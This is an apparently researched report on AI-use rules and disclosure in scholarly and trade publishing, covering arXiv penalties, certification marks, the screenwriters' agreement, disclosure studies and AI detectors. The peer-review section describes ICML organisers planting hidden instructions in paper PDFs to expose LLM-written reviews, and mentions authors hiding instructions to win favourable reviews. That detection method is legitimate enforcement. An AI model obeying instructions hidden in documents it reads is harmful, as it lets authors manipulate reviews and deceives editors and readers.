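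Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Previously, an email address from a university or other research institution was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions. The requirement won't stop someone who already has papers on the server, and it is probably hardest on researchers who don't know anyone to ask.

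### A one-year suspension for unchecked text

In May 2026 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for one year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an LLM had written. In such cases, he said, "we can't trust anything in the paper". 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. After the ban, according to Research Information, authors may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted.

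arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described something milder. He told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. Typically the restriction ends after three such papers.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper. The collaboration would identify and punish that person, and arXiv might suspend them as well. Sigurðsson said that strangers have sometimes added an entire collaboration to a paper without telling it, so checking consent is more than a formality.

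The penalty is for failing to check an LLM's output, which makes it easier to apply fairly than a ban on AI text. A moderator can show that a reference doesn't exist without a detector score. But someone who submits a paper written entirely by an LLM won't be suspended if the references are real and no chatbot's note was left in the text. As models make fewer of these mistakes, moderators will have less evidence to find.

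Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. Sigurðsson said the hard part is testing and deploying new tools, because they soon become outdated.

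### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Before AI, writing a paper took long enough that moderators had to limit only a few prolific submitters.

The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A scientist who works alone can't do that. According to Avasthi (2026), she is also allowed only three active submissions at a time, and rejected ones count towards her total.

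Avasthi, who discloses that Claude organised her complaints into a blog post, argues that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science gets published each month. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may go from question to result in days, and she considers this human science if people choose the questions and judge the answers. She is right that the limit treats a careful researcher with three good papers like someone posting generated filler. But moderators, like Wikipedia's volunteers, don't have time to read everything and tell the two apart. More moderators or better screening would be better than the limit, if arXiv can get them.

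arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, the first month of the limit, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have risen further without the limit, and one month is a short trial. But a cap on individuals does little to hold down the total if thousands of people who used to post one paper a year now post two.

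### AI-written peer reviews

Peer reviewers read papers in confidence before publication. The Digital Curation Centre (DCC) forbids reviewers for its 2027 conference from uploading any part of a submission to a generative AI tool, because this could expose personal data or somebody's intellectual property. Springer Nature also forbids reviewers from delegating the review to AI. This is a separate concern from confidentiality, because a reviewer could keep the paper confidential by running an LLM on her own computer, but the author would still not get the expert judgement that the journal promised.

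Li, a researcher at Lancaster University, examined 15 policy documents from major publishers and AI conferences in *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026). The policies require authors to disclose AI use but rarely tell reviewers how to treat the disclosure. A reviewer who dislikes AI can therefore mark down a paper because its author disclosed using AI to polish the text, and the author may have no way to object. An editor could prevent this by telling reviewers which uses the journal allows, or by withholding minor disclosures until they have submitted their reviews.

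The largest known enforcement of a rule on AI use in peer review took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference. The organisers had two policies. One banned reviewers from using LLMs at all, and the reviewers it covered had agreed to it. The other let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper.

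The organisers then hid instructions in the PDFs of the submitted papers, telling any LLM given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. A person reading the paper would not normally see these instructions. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a very long list, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. Zhou and Soulière mention that some authors had already hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews.

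In March 2026 ICML's organisers announced that they had caught 506 reviewers who had used an LLM after agreeing not to. These reviewers had written 795 of the offending reviews, about 1% of all reviews. ICML requires people who submit papers to help review others, so many reviewers are also authors. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected with the reviewers they had caught.

This evidence is far better than a detector score, because it shows that someone gave the file to an LLM and used the output. The method misses anyone who rewrote the output thoroughly or whose LLM did not follow the hidden instruction, so the true number of violations was probably higher. The penalty is harsh on co-authors who wrote a good paper and had nothing to do with the review. But the organisers punished people for breaking a promise, and reviewers who wanted some help from an LLM could have asked for the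 other policy.

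## What do writers' associations ask of their members?

Writers' associations can't stop a book from coming out, so most of what they publish about AI is advice. Authors Guild members are free to ignore its advice, but they must sign a licence to use its certification mark. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, put AI terms into a collective agreement in 2023, but those terms restricted the studios more than the writers.

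### The Authors Guild's advice

The Authors Guild revised its best practices for writers in May 2026. According to Publishers Weekly, they now have four short sections on guiding principles, risks, categories of use and recommended practices. The Guild added the risks and categories because authors kept asking which uses were acceptable, and it wanted to show that some raise fewer concerns than others. The Guild gives guidance on "background" uses, such as research or using an LLM as a sounding board, that leave the writer's own voice and thinking intact.

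The Guild also counts fine-tuning as a background use. A writer who fine-tunes a model trains it further on her own books so that it writes more like her. This classification is surprising because the previous version of the advice described authors using such a model to generate the next book in a series. The Guild argued then that fine-tuning raised fewer ethical concerns than other AI drafting because the model drew on the author's own work, but it still wanted her to disclose it.

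That earlier version told authors to use AI as an aid to their writing, not as its main source. It also told them to rewrite any LLM-generated text in their own voice before adopting it, and not to use AI to mimic other writers' styles in ways that harmed those writers' work.

It said that an author must tell her publisher about any appreciable amount of AI-generated text, characters or plot, and should tell her readers too. A later passage seemed to expect less disclosure to readers, calling for it when AI had generated "substantial" parts of a work, for instance when the author left the text mostly unrevised or followed a detailed AI outline of plot, setting and characters. Authors did not need to disclose using AI for brainstorming or copy-editing. They could put the disclosure in the acknowledgements or the byline, or even list the AI as an "author", which nearly every scholarly journal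 forbids.

The duty to publishers has some force because it follows from the warranty in the author's contract. The duty to readers is purely ethical, and an author who ignores it risks embarrassment but no penalty from the Guild.

The Authors Guild has become stricter about publishers' use of AI. Its earlier advice treated AI proofreading and editing as ordinary business that didn't raise the same concerns as training AI on an author's book. The Guild now offers authors a model contract clause that prohibits publishers from editing with AI or uploading manuscripts to AI platforms that train on them. The clause has no effect unless a publisher agrees to it, and a first-time novelist has little power to insist on it.

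### How the Human Authored mark works

Human Authored was for members only from January 2025 until March 2026, when the Authors Guild opened it to all authors of US-published books.

To use the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" logo, an author first has to prove who she is. Guild members do this when they join. Others use Veriff, an online identity-checking service, and pay $10 for each title. The author then signs a licence promising that the book meets the Guild's definition, and she receives the logo and a registration number. Readers can look up the title in a public database. If a book has several authors, each must complete these steps before any of them can download the logo, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*.

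Nobody at the Guild reads the book. The identity check shows that the applicant is a real person. That check and the limit of ten titles a year help against scammers who mass-produce titles, but neither shows that the applicant wrote the book herself.

The Guild relies on the licence for enforcement. The logo is a certification mark, a kind of trademark, so anyone who prints it without permission infringes the Guild's rights. An author who signs the licence for an AI-generated book also breaches a contract and may be liable for consumer fraud.

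### What the mark allows

When the Authors Guild opened its Human Authored certification to non-members, its terms said that using AI for research, brainstorming or outlining did not disqualify a book. Lit Hub called such exceptions "a little disappointing" and wanted a firmer line. Authors also complained. In *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, the Guild accepts that "outlining" could include a detailed AI outline that replaces human creativity, and announces a new definition that omits "brainstorming" and "outlining". Under this definition, humans must have written the text, except for a de minimis amount that AI may generate or modify, for example through a spelling checker. The Guild takes this limit from the US Copyright Office's guidance.

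The FAQ now permits using AI for brainstorming and outlining "only at a very high level". Using AI to develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the mark, even if no AI-generated text appears in the book.

Suppose a novelist has Claude invent a murder, the suspects and the solution, and then writes every sentence herself. She seems to meet the definition she signed, because it covers only the text. The Guild would say that she has broken the spirit of the programme, but the spirit would probably be much harder to enforce than the definition. The Guild took outlining off its list of permitted uses, but that did not forbid it. Her book could therefore qualify for the mark and still, on the Guild's reading, break the warranty in her publishing contract.

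The limit on editing is clearer. An author may use a common grammar checker that changes individual words, such as the one in Microsoft Word. If a tool adds text or appreciably changes it, rather than just correcting errors, the book no longer qualifies. This would rule out many writers who let an LLM polish their prose, including some who would not have to report anything to Amazon.

The definition doesn't depend on who used the tool, so an editor who ran a manuscript through an LLM could disqualify the book without the author's knowledge. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, wrote in March that an author is liable if she registers a book she "knows" contains AI-generated text, but the Guild's FAQ says that using the mark on such a book breaches the licence and doesn't mention knowledge. Mia Ballard, who says an acquaintance used AI on *Shy Girl* without telling her, would not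 be liable under Rasenberger's description but might be in breach of the licence under the FAQ's.

The FAQ tells authors not to put the mark on an AI-generated cover, saying this goes against the spirit of the programme and its usage guidelines. But the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* deal with matters such as the logo's size and position, and don't mention AI art. Authors may use AI to think of a title or compile an index.

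### Is a signed promise enough?

The publishing commentator Jane Friedman thinks the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark means little without independent verification. In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, she worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who are not entirely honest about their AI use, or who think their particular use is acceptable. One of her readers added that an author who has worked on a manuscript for years may not remember whether AI fixed a paragraph in the third draft.

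The Guild replies that publishing already relies on self-certification, because no publisher verifies an author's warranty before signing the contract. It adds in its FAQ that no one would call such a contract merely an honour system.

This is a fair answer to the charge that signed promises are worthless. But a warranty mainly settles who pays if something goes wrong. A reader in a bookshop wants to know who wrote the book, and she can't learn that from the Guild's right to sue the author later. The Guild also has only the author's promise to rely on, while a publisher's editor works through the manuscript and can ask for drafts, as Boréal did.

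The threat of a lawsuit may also be weaker than it sounds. Rasenberger says a false declaration could expose an author to hundreds of thousands of dollars in liability, but she also says any lawsuit would cost the Guild at least six figures and that it has no fund for litigation. At $10 a title, the Guild would have to certify 10,000 books by non-members to collect $100,000, before paying for identity checks and staff. Asking Amazon to take down a listing would cost much less, so most offenders probably risk that rather than a lawsuit.

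Rasenberger's better argument is that nobody needs the mark, so an author who used AI can leave it off. She would also gain little by lying at the moment, since Friedman knows of no study showing that certification raises a book's market value. But if readers start choosing books because of the mark, dishonest authors will want it too, and the Guild will need a stronger check than a signature.

There is some sign that readers want human-written work to be labelled. Friedman's copy editor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, told her she would value an "entirely human authored" signal if it meant more than "passed the captcha".

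### Marks that test the text

Verify My Writing, a rival to Human Authored, uses Pangram to give each manuscript a human score from 0 to 100 and offers a seal to books that score at least 95. Its founder told Friedman that writers pay for this out of pride and to stand out in the market.

The test could catch an author who would sign a false declaration. But it would turn away an honest writer whom Pangram wrongly flagged, and it would pass the novelist who took her murder plot from Claude. Rasenberger says no detector is accurate enough for the Guild's purposes, though the Guild may adopt one if that changes, and would then probably have to raise its fees.

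Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams, describes the Authenticity Initiative in *Dear Author, Are You Human?* The initiative charged authors $50 a year for a seal, a newsletter and some promotion, and required them to pledge not to use AI-generated content. Writer Beware questions how far a voluntary promise amounts to certification, and recalls a cover artist who falsely swore that a picture was not AI-assisted.

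Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* advertises another certificate, for publishers as well as authors. In an endorsement on the site, Margaret Atwood says that authors, publishers and booksellers will need the certificate of authenticity Books By People can provide. Authors can now choose from several logos, and readers would have to look up what each one requires.

### Britain and Canada

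The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, launched its own Human Authored scheme at the London Book Fair in March 2026. It developed the free scheme with the Authors Guild (Australian Society of Authors, *The latest AI developments*, 2026). Only members may join, and they may register books published since 2020. By 10 September, more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books (Dillon, *Human Authored*, 2026). The Society hopes to admit non-members and illustrated works later.

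When the American programme opened to non-members after around 14 months, it had certified about 5,000 titles by more than 3,000 authors. The British scheme has therefore grown at roughly the same pace. Both totals include older books, so they don't show how many new titles carry the logo.

Canada followed in November 2026. The Writers' Union of Canada limits its programme to members and, for now, to single-author books, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The author makes a legal declaration that the text is her own intellectual creation. The union won't advise authors on whether a book qualifies because, it says, only the author knows how she wrote it.

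The Canadian rules still allow AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and any other use that doesn't generate text. The American Guild had removed two of those words months earlier because its members objected. The novelist with the AI murder plot could probably register her book in Canada without breaking the rules, but the American Guild would disapprove. Books registered with either association carry the same "Human Authored" label, and readers can't tell from it that the two associations mean somewhat different things.

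John Degen, who worked on the Canadian programme at the union, describes the mark as a promise to the reader and doesn't claim that it proves anything. He makes the point in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), published in his newsletter, The Book (and Bird) Room. Nearly 100 authors had registered by the morning after the launch. Degen certified his own mystery novel through the British scheme. He says he has years of drafts to support the claim, but has no interest in showing them to people who run other writers' work through detectors.

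Friedman's demand for verification is much weaker if the mark is only a promise. But readers will believe a promise only as far as they trust the author, and she could print the same one on her copyright page without joining anything. The scheme adds a signature with legal consequences and a logo that readers may come to recognise.

The Society of Authors had less success with a code for organisations. Its *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) invited agents, publishers, producers and prize bodies to pledge to use generative AI responsibly. Davis (2026), in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*, announced it on 14 October as a "small step towards defining what ethical and responsible AI might look like". A week later the Society withdrew from the charter to listen to its members' concerns, and promised to discuss next steps at its annual meeting on 19 November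 (Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*).

The charter was voluntary and set no requirements for individual authors. It stated that it did not dismiss objections to AI, such as the unpaid use of creative work and environmental damage. But a code for using AI ethically implies that ethical use is possible, and an association may find even that hard to say if its members are angry about how companies trained the models.

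### Editors and ghostwriters

Some smaller bodies are more comfortable with AI in the text itself. ADA News' *American Association of Dental Editors and Journalists releases guidance on AI use* reports that the association's guidance accepts generative AI under three conditions. The work must keep the author's authentic voice and a substantive human contribution, people must rigorously check its accuracy, and writers must disclose AI use clearly enough for editors, reviewers and readers to judge what part it played. Publications can adapt the guidance for their own policies.

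The Authors Guild's mark depends on whether AI produced more than a trivial amount of the text. The dental editors ask whether a person contributed enough, which seems to let a dentist publish some AI-generated paragraphs if she checks and discloses them. The two groups probably differ because they publish different kinds of writing. Someone reading about a new filling material needs accurate facts and is unlikely to care much who phrased them.

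Ghostwriters have a different problem because their clients already put their names to words they didn't write. Gotham Ghostwriters' guidelines accept AI drafting but emphasize telling the client. As Mediabistro explains, even grammar tools and transcription services count as AI use, and it's unclear whether a ghostwriter may use them without the client's knowledge. The Guild's earlier advice didn't ask authors to tell their publishers about such minor uses. Ghostwriters have good reason to be stricter, since the client may be the one who signs the warranty.

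### The screenwriters' agreement

American antitrust law treats most book authors as independent businesses, so the Authors Guild can't bargain with publishers on their behalf. Screenwriters usually work as employees, so the Writers Guild of America can negotiate minimum terms for all of them. In September 2023, after a strike of almost five months, it reached an agreement with the studios that ran until 1 May 2026.

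Under the agreement, AI was not a writer and its output was not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, treatments and other writing that the union's members produce. Suppose a studio had an LLM generate a screenplay and then hired a writer to fix it. Without the AI terms, the studio could have offered her the lower rate for a rewrite and argued that the original story wasn't hers. Under the agreement, the LLM's version could not reduce her pay or credit, or disqualify her from "separated rights", which give the writer of an original script a claim to things like payments for sequels. The studio also had to tell her if any material it gave her came from AI.

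A studio could not require a writer to use an LLM. A writer could choose to use one only if the company consented and she followed its AI policies. This was the main requirement for writers in the AI terms. A member who secretly had ChatGPT draft a scene would have been breaking the agreement.

The terms did not forbid studios from generating scripts. They removed much of the financial reason to do so if a studio was going to hire a writer anyway, but they gave writers less protection against a studio that wanted no writer at all.

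The agreement also required studios to meet the union to discuss their use of AI. Written By reports that the WGA met each major studio separately and saw no evidence that studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with it. The finding about generating material is fairly weak, because a studio experimenting in private might not mention it. The finding about assignments is stronger, because studios had to tell writers when material they were given was AI-generated, and an unhappy writer could have told the union.

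If a studio broke the WGA's terms, the union could file a grievance and take the case to arbitration, much as Politico's journalists did over their AI tools, so a writer didn't have to sue a company she hoped would hire her again. The Authors Guild's model contract also says that a publisher can't require an author to use AI, but this protects only authors whose publishers agree to it. The WGA's version covered every writer working under the agreement, including beginners who couldn't have negotiated it themselves.

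## Do writers disclose their use of AI?

Most writers who use AI don't seem to disclose it, at least in scientific journals and American newspapers, where the best measurements come from. Disclosures are fairly easy to count, but most studies rely on an AI detector to find undisclosed use, so it's uncertain how much AI use goes undisclosed.

### Detected and declared use

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector, Pangram, flagged 23% of abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use. In the first half of 2025, Pangram flagged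 36% of 7,177 abstracts, but only 9% of submissions included a disclosure, so at least three-quarters of the flagged papers had none.

False positives can't explain much of this, because the detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT. But it couldn't distinguish text an LLM had generated from text an LLM had translated or edited. It flagged authors at institutions in English-speaking countries less than half as often as authors elsewhere, so many of the authors who didn't disclose LLM use may have used it only to improve their English.

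He and Bu (2025) found a far wider gap in a larger study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The share had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers then showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Their main method estimates the proportion of AI text in a large group of papers and can't show whether a particular manuscript used AI.

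The 40-to-1 ratio probably overstates concealment, because He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments. Elsevier asks for a separate statement before the reference list, and some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter that readers never see. Authors who followed their journal's rules could therefore have been counted as not disclosing their use of AI.

He and Bu also compared journals with and without AI policies. About 70% of the 5,114 journals had a policy, nearly always one requiring disclosure, and AI text increased just as fast in those journals as in the rest. Disclosure rules allow AI use, so this increase doesn't by itself mean the policies failed. But two-thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in journals with policies, about the share expected if the policies had no effect on disclosure either. The study didn't have the policies' dates,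 so some may have been too new to have an effect.

In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a different detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195, of which six included a disclosure of AI help with the writing. Some of the other 189 did not need one, since the journal's publisher introduced the requirement only in August 2023. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles that had a disclosure, perhaps because they contained too little AI text to reach its 10% threshold. If it missed a similar share of undisclosed cases, the real number of those was higher.

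Disclosure is also rare in newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers through the AI detector Pangram in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in seven. Max Spero of Pangram co-wrote the study, but in a check for false positives the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022.

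Only 14 of those 200 newspapers had a public AI policy, so most journalists who didn't disclose their AI use broke no published rule. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged opinion pieces more than six times as often as news. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives, while regular columnists used almost no AI.

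### Counts that don't need a detector

Some studies count only the AI use that authors report. BMJ Group and the JAMA Network both ask every author about it. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to BMJ Group's journals in 2024 disclosed AI use. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts at the JAMA Network's 13 journals did, with the share rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

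These figures can't show how many authors concealed their use of AI. AlFayyad and colleagues compared theirs with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, but those researchers may have used it to find papers or write code, and not for the manuscript they submitted. Perlis nevertheless told MedPage Today (2026) that AI use is "absolutely underreported".

Some disclosures may also fail to reach readers. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath's group found an acknowledgment of AI writing help in only 0.2% of the journal's published articles. The two figures cover different periods, and the first includes uses such as data analysis. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

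The newest count, De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), covers all 152 new arXiv papers in two branches of mathematics during one week in September 2026. De Bie found that 44% had a statement about AI, and 35% reported using it for the mathematics itself. He and Bu mostly studied other fields, a year and a half earlier, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend. But De Bie's figures show that disclosure can become common where people use AI for the central work of a paper and colleagues expect to hear about it.

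The other 56% of the papers had no statement. Some of their authors presumably used no AI, which is why De Bie wants people to report that too. He emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one.

### Why writers say nothing

In Oxford University Press's (OUP) 2026 survey, 74% of researchers said they didn't know what they were supposed to disclose. One respondent wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", and gave uncertainty about the rules as the reason (Heaton). Asking the editor would be safer, but hiding AI use makes sense if the author expects the editor to disapprove.

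Others didn't disclose their use of AI because nobody asked. In Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 40% of the 1,119 respondents who had published a journal article in the past year said the journal hadn't asked about AI, and another 18% weren't sure. For books, 52% said nobody had asked. Only 36% of the researchers surveyed record their AI use as they work, so even a willing author may have to remember what a chatbot did months ago. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the extent of their use.

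Many writers think polishing needs no mention, and some journals agree. Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "edit" a manuscript but not when it checks the grammar, and considers the criteria unclear. An early-career researcher quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) has his own rule of reporting only what he couldn't have done himself. This rule would exempt nearly every use of AI in writing, even drafting a discussion section, because most scientists can do that themselves.

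The confusion affects some of the most common uses of AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. All three authors are affiliated with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The scientists had all joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they probably use it more than most scientists do. Still, the study uses records of what people did, so it doesn't depend on AI detectors or people's memories.

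Fear is the other main reason for not disclosing. In the OUP survey, 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Avi Staiman, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen article and has trained thousands of researchers in using AI, lists fear first among six reasons. A paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. He also says that some authors know publishers rarely check. His company edits papers for researchers and has seen a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts, so he knows the market well but also earns money from it.

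Barbaro Simovski (2026) argues in *Nearly Everyone in Academia is Using AI* that moral disapproval of AI encourages people to hide their use of it to avoid losing status among their peers. Double standards may also contribute. Cawley (2026) reports in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* that half of the adults in a survey would publish work made mainly by AI without saying so, although they thought other people should disclose it.

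The novelist Coral Hart's advice to keep AI use secret is unfair to readers who would want to know, but it is hard to fault as career advice. The nonfiction writer who told the agent Emma Dries about using AI lost the chance to work with her. A self-published novelist can report AI use to Amazon, as its rule requires, and still keep it secret from readers, because Amazon doesn't seem to show buyers what authors report.

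### What disclosure costs

Experiments suggest that writers' fear of disclosing AI use is justified. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, describes 13 experiments on how people judge professors, analysts, creative workers and others who disclose AI use. People consistently trusted them less than those who disclosed nothing. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. These findings give writers a good reason to disclose only if they expect to be found out.

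Experiments on news have more mixed results. Russell and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that disclosure changes how readers judge identical content, and that readers find a story less credible when they learn that a machine wrote it. Yet labels often don't make a text less persuasive. A reader may think less of a writer and still accept her argument, so disclosure may do less harm to a politician who wants to change minds than to a freelancer who needs another commission.

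How much AI use the writer admits to probably also matters. In one survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30%, still a low figure, with news produced by people and AI together. A writer who had an LLM shorten two paragraphs therefore has reason to prefer a specific statement to a general "made with AI" label.

Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosing AI use makes editors more likely to reject a manuscript. Before peer review, editors at the AACR's journals rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text substantially more often than others. Disclosure can't be the main reason, since most of those authors hadn't disclosed any AI use, and the papers may instead have been worse.

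### Why concealment can pay

Suppose publishing an article is worth $1,000 to a writer, and she has a 30% chance of acceptance. If she discloses her AI use, the chance falls to 27%, which costs her $30 on average. If she conceals it, there is a 1-in-200 chance that someone finds out and she loses $4,000 in cancelled work. Concealment therefore costs her $20 on average, so she will choose it if she cares only about money.

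These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever disclosure costs more than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of being caught. Doubling that chance to 1 in 100 would raise the average cost of concealment to $40, making disclosure the better choice. Doubling the penalty would in theory have the same effect, but it would also double the harm to anyone wrongly accused. The remaining option is to reduce the cost of disclosure to below $20, which doesn't require catching anyone.

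A new rule may also deter people for a while. After the AACR banned AI in peer review in late 2023, the detector flagged fewer reviews, but the number soon began to rise again, perhaps because reviewers had noticed that nothing happened to those who ignored the ban.

Many writers are more honest than the one in the example, but they are worse off for it, because only writers who disclose their use of AI pay the $30. Readers may also conclude that the few who disclose are the only ones using AI, which makes the stigma harder to remove.

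### Would forms, narrower duties or protection help?

The easiest remedy for nondisclosure is to ask every author directly whether they used AI. BMJ Group and the JAMA Network did so and received disclosures with 5.7% and 2.7% of submissions, far above the 0.1% that He and Bu found in published papers. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of asking, because He and Bu counted only help with writing and probably missed some disclosures. But requiring an answer also means that an author who wants to conceal AI use has to make a false statement rather than just leave something out.

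A good form could also improve the disclosures themselves. Most of the journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* expected authors to name the tool, describe the task and accept responsibility, but often found this information missing or in the wrong place. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which presents a form-based tool for writing disclosures, argues that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, even though authors find it difficult and worry about how their AI use will look.

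The AACR required authors to disclose AI use, but at least three-quarters of those whose abstracts were flagged for it in early 2025 didn't. A disclosure form helps people who forgot or didn't know the rule, but it doesn't change the incentives for those who have decided that being honest would harm them too much.

Another remedy is to require less disclosure. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, would match disclosure to risk and separate minor language help from uses that affect a manuscript's structure or the interpretation of data. At BMJ Group, 87% of the authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing, and only 28% reported any other purpose. A narrower duty would spare most of these authors from disclosing and let editors concentrate on the rest. But it would be harder to enforce, because detectors can't reliably distinguish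 polishing from drafting. An author whose paper was flagged could say that she had used AI only to correct her English.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals and conferences to move the other way and urgently require detailed disclosure. He sets an example by disclosing, in two sentences, that he used an LLM to find and check facts, help with the bibliography and remind him of words he could define but not recall, and that he wrote all the text himself. A year-long research project would need a longer disclosure, and better records than most researchers keep. De Bie's advice is a sensible compromise because it asks for detail where an AI mistake could make the result wrong. He asks authors to specify which theorem or section an AI contributed to and how, and recommends, but doesn't require, that they mention help with language.

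Protecting writers who disclose AI use would reduce the cost of disclosure. Staiman wants publishers to state clearly whether AI use will affect the review of a paper, and reviewers would need the instructions that Li found missing from most policies. If a promise not to penalize disclosure cut the writer's loss in the example from three percentage points to one, disclosure would cost her $10, half as much as concealment. A journal could test whether reviewers kept the promise by showing disclosures to a random half of them and comparing the two groups' scores.

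Novelists and newsletter writers are harder to protect, because no publisher can promise how readers will react. An agent can at least say in advance which uses of AI she accepts, as Niumata does, and then not penalize writers who admit to them.

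## Can detectors or drafts show who wrote a text?

An editor who doubts a writer's word can run the text through an AI detector or ask to see the drafts. The best detectors have become good at recognising an LLM's wording, but they can't show who put it there, and the worst label nearly everything as AI. Drafts can sometimes clear a writer, but a writer can also use AI on every draft she keeps.

### How a trained detector works

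The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* explains that detectors respond to patterns such as sentence rhythm, vocabulary and how predictable each word is. The detector Pangram is a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories from correctly labelled examples, so nobody writes these patterns into it as rules. Pangram's founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, described the method in a 2024 technical report.

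Developers of AI detectors start with text that a person certainly wrote, for instance a hotel review from before ChatGPT. They then have an LLM write a similar review of the same hotel and give the classifier both. Because the two reviews share a subject and differ only in wording, the classifier can't succeed by associating hotels with human writing. After each guess, the training software compares the answer with the label and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

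Next they run the classifier on a much bigger collection of human text and look for false positives, which are human texts wrongly labeled as AI. They add each one to the training set with a new LLM counterpart, then train the classifier again. This focuses the training on the human writing that is hardest to classify correctly.

The finished classifier gives each passage a score, and the company decides how high the score must be for the passage to count as AI. A high threshold means fewer human passages are wrongly flagged, but more AI text is missed. In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, Friedman (2026) reports that Pangram says it would rather miss AI text than flag human writing. She also describes how an editor who scans a novel may find the first seven paragraphs of Chapter 1 labeled human, the next 18 AI and the last human again, while Chapter 17 is labeled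 entirely human and Chapter 30 entirely AI.

Plagiarism software shows an editor the older text that a submission matches, so she can compare them herself. An AI detector has no older text to show, so when it highlights a paragraph, the editor and the accused writer have to take its judgement on trust. The novelist Vanessa Riley complains about these opaque methods, and also compares using AI to detect AI to a fox watching the hen house. The comparison is the weaker objection, because a classifier trained for this single task can be tested on texts of known origin, whatever technology it uses.

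### What the wording leaves out

A detector examines only a text's wording, so it misses AI used to plot, research, outline or critique a draft. A low score therefore can't show that a writer obeyed a rule like the Nebula Awards', which covers the whole writing process.

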